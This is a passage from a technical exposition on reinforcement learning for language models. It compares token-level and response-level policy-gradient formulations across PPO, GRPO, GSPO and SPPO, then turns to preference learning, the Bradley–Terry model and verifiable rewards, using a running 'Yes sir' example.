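The transition rule drops out of this formula because it does not depend on $\theta$, as Shen and colleagues show. The token-level and whole-response formulas are then equal for each sampled response, not only on average, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities and because, with a single reward at the end and no discount, $G_t = R(x,y)$ for every token. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) write the two versions as one equation in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*.

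Suppose the model writes "Yes sir", choosing "Yes" with probability 0.7 and then "sir" with probability 0.2, and receives a reward of 1. Let the parameters be the logits (the inputs to the softmax) in each state. The bandit gradient is the gradient of the response's log probability, which is $\log 0.14 = \log 0.7 + \log 0.2$. It is $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$ for the "Yes" logit and $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ for the "sir" logit. Treating the tokens as two actions, each with a return of 1, gives the same gradient.

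A discount factor below 1 would give earlier tokens smaller returns than later ones, instead of equal returns. Lambert explains that implementations use $\gamma = 1$ to help the algorithm treat all tokens as part of one action.

The researcher Eric Jang suggested on a podcast that multi-step reinforcement learning on language models has higher variance than the single-step version, because variance grows quadratically with length. He corrected this in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (Jang, 2026) by writing out both estimators, which are equal. Long responses can make gradients noisy, but relabelling the tokens as separate actions adds no noise.

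### Where the two descriptions lead to different algorithms

The equality holds for plain REINFORCE on fresh samples. Practical algorithms add a baseline, corrections for old data, clipping and often length normalisation. It matters whether developers apply each of these to tokens or to whole responses.

A baseline is a number that the algorithm subtracts from the reward to reduce noise. It leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as it doesn't depend on the action. In the bandit, it can therefore depend only on the prompt, while in the token-level process it can depend on the whole prefix.

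Suppose "Yes" and "Yes sir" earn 1 and the other two responses earn 0. The example policy has a value of 0.7 at the prompt and 1 after "Yes". If the model writes "Yes sir", subtracting the prompt's value from the reward gives both words a weight of 0.3. Subtracting the value of the prefix before each word instead gives "Yes" a weight of 0.3 and "sir" a weight of 0, because the response was already certain to earn 1 after "Yes".

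The prompt-level baseline also gives "sir" no credit on average. After "Yes", the model writes "sir" 20% of the time, which raises the number for "sir" by 0.8 × 0.3, and stops 80% of the time, which lowers it by 0.2 × 0.3. Weighted by how often they occur, these changes cancel, but they add noise that the prefix-level baseline avoids.

PPO's second network, called the critic, estimates these prefix values and is typically as large as the policy. PPO combines the estimates using generalised advantage estimation (GAE):

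$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate values cancel and leave $G_t - V(s_t)$, which gives the right gradient on average even if the critic is inaccurate. Smaller values of $\lambda$ reduce noise but bias the gradient when the critic is inaccurate.

The second difference is in how to correct for responses that an older version of the policy generated. Importance sampling weights each sample by its new probability divided by its old one. For a whole response, this ratio is the product of the token ratios. If each of 500 tokens has become 1% more likely, the product is $1.01^{500} \approx 145$. A few responses with very large weights can then dominate a batch.

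Using token ratios avoids the problem, since each is only 1.01, but it changes what the algorithm estimates. Han and Hu show that response ratios give an unbiased estimate of $\nabla J$, while token ratios give an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a substitute objective. This objective uses prefixes sampled from the old policy and scores each token by its advantage under that policy.

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) justifies token ratios as a first-order approximation. If each ratio is $1 + \delta_t$, their product is roughly $1 + \sum_t \delta_t$. If the probability of each of 500 tokens rises by 0.01%, the approximation gives 1.05 and the exact product is 1.051. If each rises by 1%, the approximation gives 6 and the exact product is 145. Token ratios are therefore sound for small updates but can become unreliable even when the change to each token looks harmless.

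PPO uses clipping to limit how far an update can move probabilities. Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio of new to old probability above $1 + \varepsilon$ when the advantage is positive, or below $1 - \varepsilon$ when it is negative. Clipping by token can remove one token's contribution to the update while the other tokens still contribute, whereas clipping by response keeps or drops all the tokens together.

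Liu, Meng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on mathematical problems using several algorithms with the same rewards. Three common methods with ratios in their loss collapsed partway through training. They blame PPO's one-sided clipping, which leaves a large ratio unbounded when the advantage is negative. Versions without ratios were stable, but without clipping they degenerated into trivial outputs that earned the reward for correct formatting. Clipping prevented this even though it affected only about 1% of ratios. Yao and colleagues similarly conclude that clipping contributes much more than importance sampling to the stability of GRPO, a popular method.

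The last difference is length normalisation. The policy gradient sums over tokens without dividing by length, but many implementations average over the tokens of each response. A token in a 100-token response then counts ten times as much as one in a 1,000-token response with the same advantage, which changes the direction of the update.

### PPO's mixture of response and token rewards

In RLHF, PPO combines both descriptions. The reward model scores the response once, and the algorithm pays this score at the end token. It also charges the penalty for departing from the reference policy at every token. In Shen and colleagues' formulation, the reward for token $t$ is

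$$r_t = \mathbf{1}[t = T]\,\hat r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[t=T]$ is 1 at the end token and 0 elsewhere. Suppose that "Yes sir" has a score of 1, that $\beta = 0.1$, and that the reference policy gives both "Yes" and the following "sir" a probability of 0.5:

| Token | New probability | Reference probability | Log of the ratio | Reward |
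|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.34 | −0.034 |
| sir | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.92 | +0.092 |
| end | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Whole response | 0.14 | 0.25 | −0.58 | 1.058 |

"Sir" gets a small bonus because the model now writes it less often than the reference policy does. The log-ratios for the tokens add up to the log-ratio for the whole response, whose average is the KL divergence in the usual objective. Applying the penalty to each token therefore leaves the objective unchanged. The tokens no longer have identical returns, because a later token's return omits the penalties before it, but the token-level and whole-response gradients are still equal on average.

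PPO calculates these rewards when the model writes the response and holds them fixed while it updates the policy. The score reaches earlier tokens only through GAE. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and a 500-token response, the last term of the sum is multiplied by about $10^{-11}$ in the first token's advantage estimate. That estimate therefore gets its information about the quality of the response almost entirely from the critic's estimates for the prefixes in between. If those don't distinguish good prefixes from bad ones, PPO has little useful information about most tokens, even though each one has a reward.

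### GRPO and its even split

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024 and later used to train DeepSeek-R1, does without a critic. For each prompt, the model writes a group of $G$ responses with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the response receives this same number:

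$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

If two of eight responses are correct, and rewards are 1 or 0, the correct ones get about +1.73 and the other six about −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, the group teaches the model nothing. The full objective, leaving out the KL penalty, is

$$J_{\mathrm{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{mean}_{i}\,\operatorname{mean}_{t}\,\min\big(w_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \bar w_{i,t}\hat A_i\big)\Big],$$

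where $w_{i,t}$ is the importance ratio of a single token and $\bar w_{i,t}$ is the same ratio after clipping to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. The inner mean runs over the tokens of one response, and the outer mean over the responses in the group. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 3* contrasts a token-level view, which it associates with PPO and GAE, with a view of the entire response as one action. GRPO straddles this division, because it computes advantages by response but ratios and clipping by token.

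### The argument of "RL in Name Only?"

GRPO's even split led to a sharper question: does this kind of training deserve to be called reinforcement learning at all? Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only*, argue that it amounts to a form of supervised fine-tuning. Their argument rests on the following premises:

1. A state consists of the prompt and the tokens the model has already chosen, and the next state follows with certainty. Writing therefore resembles assembling one arm of a bandit more than moving through an environment.
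2. The reward depends only on the finished response. An external verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.
3. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, and so makes no attempt to identify which tokens mattered.

The derivation starts from GRPO's objective. Samineni and colleagues drop the KL penalty, assume that all ratios lie within the clipping range, and move the shared advantage outside the sum over tokens. With rewards of 0 or 1, only two advantages remain for each prompt, a positive $A^+$ and a negative $A^-$. When the ratios are close to 1, the gradient becomes

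$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\Big(\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\frac{A^+}{|y_i|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x) + \sum_{i\ \text{wrong}}\frac{A^-}{|y_i|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\Big)\Big].$$

Like supervised fine-tuning, GRPO follows the gradient of a text's log-probability. But in GRPO the model generates the texts, a verifier labels them correct or wrong, and training raises the probability of the correct ones and lowers that of the wrong ones. Samineni and colleagues call this filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. They infer that GRPO's benefit comes from sampling and filtering, and that the method may only refine abilities the pretrained model already had.

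To test the equivalence, they trained models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Every method sampled five responses per prompt. One version of fine-tuning used only correct responses, another only wrong ones, and a third used both with constant weights of equal size. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for two sizes of the Qwen-2.5 model:

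| Method | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.07 | 0.05 | 22.67 | 0.09 |
| GRPO | 55.87 | 37.73 | 78.24 | 71.43 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 55.19 | 42.43 | 76.87 | 70.82 |
| Fine-tuning, correct only | 51.71 | 44.01 | 74.98 | 53.57 |
| Fine-tuning, wrong only | 55.27 | 0.00 | 76.04 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuning, both | 55.72 | 37.86 | 76.37 | 65.89 |

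On GSM8K, fine-tuning on both kinds of response stayed within two points of GRPO. This also held for larger models. On Qwen3-8B, GRPO scored 92.1, PPO 91.8 and fine-tuning 91.5. The differences were larger on Countdown, where GRPO led by 5.5 points on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The choice of 1,000 test problems would not easily explain a gap of that size.

A gap in the other direction appeared when Llama-3.2-3B, trained on GSM8K, was tested on the harder MATH-500. GRPO lowered its score from 40.8 to 34.0, while fine-tuning on both kinds of response raised it to 49.4. The methods perform similarly on many of these tests, but the results don't show that they are interchangeable.

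### How far the argument holds

The premises mix properties of the decision process with properties of one algorithm, GRPO. GRPO splits credit evenly across tokens, but PPO assigns them different advantages given the same states, transitions and final reward. In the example, the value is 1 after "Yes" and 0 after "No" whether or not an algorithm uses this information.

Deterministic transitions don't remove the sequential structure either. Evaluating intermediate positions helps in solving a Rubik's cube from a known starting position, even though the solution could be described as a single choice among complete lists of moves.

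Samineni and colleagues also object that GRPO rewards tokens without considering the expected return from intermediate states. But with one reward at the end and no discount, the observed return from every token onwards is the final reward, so giving each token the same number is the standard policy gradient. Over many samples, the updates to irrelevant tokens cancel out, as they did for "sir", though the even split adds noise to the gradient estimate.

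The equivalence also means that these fine-tuning methods are forms of reinforcement learning. The version that trains on both correct and incorrect responses gives them weights of +0.5 and −0.5, which are the values of $R - 0.5$ for rewards of 1 and 0, so it is REINFORCE with a constant baseline of 0.5. Training only on correct responses corresponds to a baseline of zero. The experimental versions also kept GRPO's importance ratios and clipping and, like GRPO, skipped groups in which all responses were right or all were wrong. One would expect similar results because the updates are so similar.

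Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, raises the probability of a fixed collection of texts, usually from another source, and never deliberately lowers the probability of any text. Yao and colleagues derive the group-mean update another way, as one step on a loss that compares pairs of responses, without assuming that the current policy wrote them. Readers therefore learn little about the update from whether it is called "reinforcement learning" or "fine-tuning". Yao and colleagues also show that plain REINFORCE can converge to a poor policy if its samples come from an unsuitable distribution, which is a reason to keep sampling from the current model.

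The reduction is also narrower than the title suggests, because it needs a reward with only two values. A reward model trained on preferences gives many different scores, so responses don't divide into two equally weighted groups, although the log-probabilities are still weighted. The conclusion about novel abilities doesn't follow from the algebra. A policy gradient can only reweight what the model samples, but repeated updates change what it samples next, so a response that was very rare at first can become common.

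The GSM8K comparisons still give reason to doubt that detailed credit assignment helps. PPO's critic brought no visible gain over GRPO, and GRPO's adaptive weights brought none over constant weights. To support a claim that an algorithm benefits from distinguishing between tokens, researchers need to show that it improves on the simpler approach of treating them all alike.

### Why responses get longer

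The DeepSeek-R1 paper reported that responses grew longer during training and linked this to behaviours such as self-checking and backtracking. Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to how GRPO distributes advantages.

Suppose two wrong responses each have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. After division by length, each token receives −0.01 in the short response and −0.001 in the long one. Training therefore discourages long wrong responses less per token, and they become more common relative to short ones. Among correct responses, dividing by length favours short ones. When most wrong answers come from hard problems, the model can learn to write longer responses to the problems it fails to solve.

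The measurements for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown fit this account. Under GRPO, wrong responses first became shorter and then much longer, while correct ones lengthened only slightly. Fine-tuning on both kinds of response produced a similar pattern. Fine-tuning on correct responses alone kept lengths roughly constant, which suggests that the wrong responses caused the growth.

However, the calculation depends on dividing by length, which is separate from giving all tokens the same advantage. Under the plain policy gradient, each token in both wrong responses would receive −1. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes the division but still gives all tokens the same advantage. Samineni and colleagues mention it, but their experiments don't include GRPO without the division, so they can't separate the two possible causes of longer responses. They also don't rule out that some of the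 extra text helps, but they do show that growing length alone is weak evidence of better reasoning.

### GSPO and ratios for whole responses

If the reward belongs to the whole response, developers could also compute the ratios and clipping by response. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, do this in GSPO, which Alibaba used to train its Qwen3 models. They keep GRPO's group-based advantage and replace the token ratios with

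$$s_i(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}.$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Five hundred ratios of 1.01 give 1.01, whereas their product is about 145. Every token in a response has the same weight in the gradient, and clipping applies to the whole response.

Zheng and colleagues argue that the unit of optimisation should match the unit of reward. They call GRPO's objective "ill-posed" because it bases each token's correction on a single draw from that token's distribution. That criticism is too strong, since Han and Hu show that token ratios estimate a well-defined substitute objective. GSPO's own ratio isn't the exact correction either, because taking a root of the product of token ratios keeps it from becoming extreme but makes the estimate biased. The better argument for GSPO is that it controls noise.

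Averaging makes the ratios so stable that GSPO needs a much narrower clipping range. Zheng and colleagues set the limits at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. If one token in a 500-token response becomes 30% more likely and nothing else changes, the geometric mean rises to about 1.0005. When the advantage is positive, GSPO then excludes the entire response from the update, whereas GRPO excludes only that token.

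"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" compares GSPO with GRPO on a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, splitting each batch into four parts and updating the model on each. With the same computation, GSPO achieved higher training rewards and better results on mathematics and programming benchmarks, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO. This suggests that much of the training signal GRPO kept was noise.

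The model's architecture explains part of the advantage. It is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. After each update, about 10% of the experts that process a given response change, so individual token ratios fluctuate sharply. GRPO trained properly only when the researchers stored the old choice of experts and reused it. GSPO didn't need this workaround, because the probability of a whole response was much steadier. The result is strong evidence for using response ratios in mixture-of-experts models, but weaker evidence for using them in models that send every token through the same network.

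*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) criticises GSPO for obscuring which tokens deserve credit and for needing clipping limits that can slow learning. The criticism about credit applies equally to GRPO, whose token ratios measure how much each token's probability has changed, not how useful the token was. Zheng and colleagues provide a variant, GSPO-token, that allows a different advantage for each token and is identical to GSPO when all the advantages are equal. *Glasseek* (October 2026), a training recipe for search agents, still builds its objective on GSPO.

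### SPPO and a critic for the prompt alone

GRPO and GSPO both need several responses to each prompt to calculate a baseline, which makes training slow. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, return to a critic but ask it to evaluate only the prompt. The critic estimates $V(x)$, the probability that the model will solve the problem, and every token receives the advantage $R(x,y) - V(x)$. One response per prompt is enough. Despite its full name, Sequence-Level PPO, the method keeps PPO's ratios and clipping for individual tokens:

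| Method | Baseline | Advantage | Ratios and clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic on each prefix | Different for each token | By token |
| GRPO | Group mean | Same for all tokens | By token |
| GSPO | Group mean | Same for all tokens | By response |
| SPPO | Critic on the prompt | Same for all tokens | By token |

Wang and colleagues trained two DeepSeek-R1 models, distilled into smaller Qwen models, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks:

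| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.96 | 52.49 |
| PPO | 44.06 | 56.44 |
| GRPO, 8 responses per prompt | 47.08 | 57.44 |
| SPPO | 48.06 | 58.11 |
| SPPO with a 1.5B critic | – | 58.56 |

SPPO matched GRPO's best performance with a 5.9-fold speedup, and using a smaller critic for the 7-billion-parameter model cut memory use by 12.8%. Its lead in accuracy is less certain, because most of the one-point difference on the smaller model, and all of the difference between GRPO and standard SPPO on the larger one, comes from AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems. The savings in computation are therefore a better reason to use SPPO than its scores.

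PPO left the smaller model performing worse than it had before training. Wang and colleagues found that the estimates from PPO's critic separated correct from incorrect responses only near the end of the text. They also gave PPO the loss function that SPPO uses for its critic, and training still deteriorated, so the loss alone doesn't explain SPPO's success.

They attribute the success to treating reasoning as a bandit, but the more direct explanation is that predicting success from a half-finished argument is hard, and a bad prediction for every prefix can be worse than one reasonable prediction for the prompt. An accurate critic on prefixes would give the correct gradient with less noise than a critic on the prompt, as in the "Yes sir" example. Their PPO runs used $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, so even a poor baseline shouldn't bias the gradient on fresh samples.

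## What it means for the reward to be missing

PPO, GRPO and the other algorithms in the previous section use a score for each finished response. In preference learning, labellers only choose between responses, so researchers call the reward missing. This can mean that a reward exists but the learner never receives it, or that there is no reward at all.

### Four kinds of feedback

Suppose that in the running example, "Yes sir" has a return of 3, "Yes" has 2, "No sir" has 1 and "No" has 0. Token rewards of 2 for "Yes", 1 for "sir" and 0 for "No" and the end token would produce these returns. The table shows what a learner could receive after the model has written the responses "Yes sir" and "Yes".

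| Situation | What the learner receives | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at every step | A number for each token | 2, 1, 0 for "Yes sir"; 2, 0 for "Yes" |
| Total at the end | A number for each response | 3 and 2 |
| Latent reward | A choice that depends on the returns | "Yes sir" over "Yes" |
| Preferences alone | A choice with no returns behind it | "Yes sir" over "Yes" |

The thermostat's owner can supply a reward at every step, and a program that checks answers can supply the total reward at the end. The learner receives the same data whether the reward is latent or only preferences exist. These last two cases differ only in what researchers assume about how labellers choose.

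Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, assume a latent reward that gives every trajectory a score that is "neither known nor queryable". The learner gets only one bit of feedback per pair of trajectories, whereas in the earlier work they contrast this with, it sees each trajectory's total reward. They judge the learner by how far its policies fall short of the best possible score, so the unseen reward still defines its goal.

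*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) starts from preferences alone and defines a preference model as any function that takes a prompt and two responses and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The four returns above and a rule for turning returns into choices fix the probabilities for all six pairs of responses. Without returns, the six probabilities can take any values, including combinations that no returns could produce.

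The term "reward-free" is ambiguous. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) use it only to mean that the learner observes no reward. They generate test labels from a hidden reward, but their method assumes only that some objective, not necessarily a reward function, determines which behaviour is better.

### Where the notation MDP\R comes from

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the notation $\text{MDP}\backslash R$ for a decision process without its reward function, where the backslash is the symbol for removing an element from a set. Their example was highway driving, which requires balancing speed, distance from other cars, a preferred lane and many other factors. They could drive competently but did not believe they could write down how to weigh these factors.

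They nevertheless assumed that a "true" reward exists, of the form $R^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s)$. Here $\phi(s)$ lists features of the state, such as whether the car has just hit another, and $w^*$ contains the unknown weights. The learner gets an expert's demonstrations instead of preferences. The value of a policy is $w^* \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ lists the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy. If a learner's feature totals are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, its value is within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's for every weight vector of length at most 1. The learner can therefore do about as well as the expert under the true reward without learning what that reward is.

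Sun and van der Schaar apply the notation to language models and conclude that the reward has to come from data. They describe supervised fine-tuning as imitation, because it copies demonstrations directly. Fitting a reward model and then optimising it is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour or choices. Comparing responses is easier than writing them, so a model trained on comparisons can surpass the people who would otherwise have written its examples.

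### From robot swarms to neural networks

Learning from comparisons began with problems in which experts could neither write a reward nor give a demonstration. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) was motivated by swarms of robots. The desired behaviour belongs to the whole swarm, so it is hard to say what a single robot should be rewarded for, but an expert can still watch the robots and judge their behaviour.

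The same researchers had introduced a procedure in 2011 in which a robot demonstrates a policy and an expert compares it with the best one so far. The robot then updates a utility function and searches for a better policy. To score a whole trajectory, the function takes the share of time the robot spent in each type of sensor and motor state and multiplies it by a learned weight. APRIL added a method for choosing which policy to show next. It learned a competent policy from about two dozen rankings on each of two standard test problems, using a car's momentum to climb a hill and planning a simulated cancer treatment. Akrour and colleagues wanted a good policy and treated the utility function as a means of finding one.

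Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, questioned whether rewards need to be numerical. Their "striking though telling" example was an earlier cancer study that assigned a reward of −60 to a patient's death. They require only a partial order over trajectories, in which some are better than others and some pairs are incomparable.

Suppose labellers care about both correctness and politeness but won't weigh one against the other. "Yes sir" is then the best response and "No" the worst, while "Yes" and "No sir" are incomparable. Fürnkranz and colleagues call one policy better than another if, for every response, it is at least as likely to produce that response or something better. The example policy from earlier produces "Yes" or better 70% of the time and "Yes sir" 14% of the time. A policy that writes "Yes sir" and "No sir" equally often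 has a 50% chance of each, so neither policy is better. Comparing expected returns would favour the second policy, by 2 to 1.69, but the rewards behind those returns weigh correctness against politeness in a way the labellers never specified.

*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) brought these approaches into one framework. It starts with an $\text{MDP}\backslash R$ and adds a probability $\mathcal{P}(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)$ that the expert prefers trajectory $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$. The learner doesn't know these probabilities and sees only the expert's choices. It can use them to fit a utility function, fit a model of the preferences between pairs, or adjust the policy directly.

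All three approaches exist for language models. RLHF with a reward model fits a utility function, and Lang and colleagues' method for conversations fits a model of preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the policy without a separate reward model, but its derivation, as Sun and van der Schaar present it, still starts by assuming a latent reward that governs the preferences.

### Testing with and without a known reward

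In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled up the utility approach with neural networks. People compared pairs of video clips lasting one to two seconds, a reward network learned from their choices, and a policy learned to maximise the predicted reward. All three processes ran at the same time, so people kept judging the agent's latest behaviour.

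Christiano and colleagues distinguish two ways of evaluating such a system. In a quantitative evaluation, a known reward $r$ *generates* the preferences, meaning that the clip with the larger sum of $r$ is always preferred. Researchers hide $r$ during training and then measure how much of it the agent collects. In a qualitative evaluation, no reward is known, so researchers describe a goal in words, and a person watches the agent and judges how well it meets the goal.

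To hide the reward from the agent, the researchers had to change the simulated robot tasks. Episodes normally end when a robot falls over, and the agent could have learned from these endings that falling matters. The researchers replaced them with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. They also removed the usual penalties for large motor forces, because a person watching a video can't see those forces.

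With 700 human comparisons, the agents came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 1,400 artificial comparisons computed from the hidden reward, they did slightly better than agents that received the reward itself. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gave more guidance along the way. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. The agent matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some but failed to pass the first level of Q*bert.

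For the qualitative evaluation, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without a written reward for a backflip. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

Artificial comparisons are generated from a known reward, so they can show whether a method recovers that reward but not whether human choices come from one. In one task with a four-legged robot, human comparisons worked better than artificial ones, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer an upright robot. Those people were not simply reporting the hidden reward. The car-dealing experiment of Lang and colleagues also allowed quantitative evaluation, because the sale price was a known reward. For a goal such as helpfulness, only qualitative evaluation is available.

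### From returns to choices

To learn a reward from choices, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Write $R(\tau) = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t)$ for the return of a trajectory. The probability of preferring $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is

$$\mathcal{P}(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{\exp R(\tau_1)}{\exp R(\tau_1) + \exp R(\tau_2)} = \sigma\big(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

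Only the difference between the returns matters. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and differences of 1, 2 and 3 give 0.731, 0.881 and 0.953. In the example, this yields the following probabilities of preferring the response in the row to the one in the column:

| | Yes | No sir | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes sir (3) | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.953 |
| Yes (2) | – | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| No sir (1) | – | – | 0.731 |

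Chess players' Elo ratings work the same way. A difference of 1 in return corresponds to about 174 Elo points. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that economists know the formula as the binary logit model of choice.

Developers fit a reward model $\hat r$ by making the observed choices as probable as possible. If $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one, they minimise

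$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-)\big).$$

Suppose labellers compare "Yes sir" with "Yes" 1,000 times and choose "Yes sir" 731 times. The average loss is 0.693 if the reward model gives both the same score, 0.582 if "Yes sir" scores 1 higher, and 0.856 if it scores 3 higher. The loss is lowest when the difference is 1. No labeller said how much better "Yes sir" was, and this estimate comes entirely from how often they chose "Yes" instead.

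In real data, few pairs of responses appear more than once, so a reward model has to generalise from similar texts. Sun and van der Schaar therefore distinguish the classical Bradley–Terry method, which estimates a separate score for each item, from Bradley–Terry regression, which predicts scores from features of the items. Reward models use regression, with features from a pretrained language model.

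### What the model assumes

The Bradley–Terry model over returns combines four assumptions:

- A score exists for every response, and choices depend only on differences between scores.
- All labellers share the same scores.
- The score of a response is the sum of the rewards for its steps.
- Labellers make random errors, which become rarer with larger differences according to the logistic function.

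In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), Lambert, Gilbert and Zick trace the idea of measurable preferences from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 through the philosophers Jeremy Bentham and Frank Ramsey. They note that some economists consider preferences prohibitively hard to measure because people also have preferences about their own preferences. In control engineering, where much of the mathematics comes from, a reward is a fixed function of state and action, whereas human preferences drift over time. Data collection can hide such problems. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as incomparable but left those pairs out of the data, so the reward network was never trained on them.

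Pooling choices from many people produces a single score even if they disagree, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cautions that this score depends on how developers sampled and combined the choices. The InstructGPT labellers' 73% agreement rate is consistent with people who share the same scores but make random errors, or with people who make no errors but have different tastes.

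The assumption that rewards add up is restrictive for robots. Christiano and colleagues sum rewards over a clip without discounting, which assumes that people don't care when in the clip something happens. Pacchiano and colleagues drop the assumption that rewards add up and score the trajectory as a whole, so the best action may depend on the entire history.

For complete responses from a language model, assuming that rewards add up doesn't restrict the possible scores, because the state contains the entire history. If "No sir" had a return of −1, the token "sir" could have a reward of 1 after "Yes" and −1 after "No". More generally, the end token can receive the whole score, as in PPO. Additivity becomes restrictive only if researchers limit the form of the rewards, for example by giving "sir" the same value everywhere. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language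 Models* (2026) treats the sum of rewards as one possible score for predicting preferences.

Under the logistic function, a labeller would choose the worse of two clips only about once in 22,000 comparisons if their returns differed by 10. Real people misread or click the wrong button more often than that, however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, which changes the probability of choosing the better clip to $0.9\,\sigma(\cdot) + 0.05$. For a difference of 3, this probability falls from 0.953 to 0.907, and it never exceeds 0.95. One wrong click at a difference of 10 then adds about 3 to the loss instead of 10, so it distorts the fitted reward less.

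Artificial data can violate the assumption in the opposite direction. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) points out that the Bradley–Terry model requires noise with a particular structure, but an artificial labeller that always picks the higher return produces none.

### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a verifiable reward makes labellers unnecessary. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a program gives the same score every time at almost no cost, and developers know exactly what it computes. The guide recommends making a task verifiable whenever possible, but says this mostly fails for open-ended helpfulness.

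In the example, a checker could give 1 to responses that begin with "Yes" and 0 to the others. The learner would then receive its reward directly, as a total at the end of the response. A checker removes uncertainty about the reward by narrowing what the reward measures. Here, "Yes" and "Yes sir" would get the same reward, so the preference for "sir" would be lost.

Sun and van der Schaar argue that the reward is missing even in mathematics. They write that "we do not have a mathematical oracle" to determine whether an outcome is correct, so the reward must come from data. Later in the survey, however, they describe correctness in mathematics as "often easily verifiable" and say that training on mathematics needs no neural reward model.

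The two statements are easier to reconcile if we read the first as a claim about where a checker gets its information. A program that marks answers to school problems compares them with reference answers that somebody had to supply. It can't mark a new problem without a reference answer, and a match doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. As a general claim about mathematics, though, the first statement is too strong. If a model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a proof checker can verify every step without a reference answer. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

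Even with reference answers, developers have to decide what counts as a match. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) reports training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on math problems twelve times with a default checker and twelve times with a stricter one, using the same random seeds. The two groups were almost equally accurate on held-out problems when graded by the default checker (difference 0.008, interval −0.019 to 0.036). When graded by the strict checker, average accuracy was 0.631 for the models trained with it and 0.520 for those trained with the default.

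Almost all of that gap came from two seeds. On those seeds, the strict checker scored the default-trained runs more than 0.5 lower than their counterparts. Those two models had apparently drifted toward answers that one checker accepted and the other rejected. Two seeds out of twelve are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that the choice of checker can matter.

Sun and van der Schaar are right that a checker isn't the same as correctness, but a mathematician can prove it when a checker gets a sum wrong. If a reward model scores "Yes" above "Yes sir", the only evidence against that score is more human judgement.

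### Preferences and checkers in current training

Checkers have taken over part of the work that preferences once did, and how much depends on the recipe. Lambert describes the stages of three influential models, and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent one:

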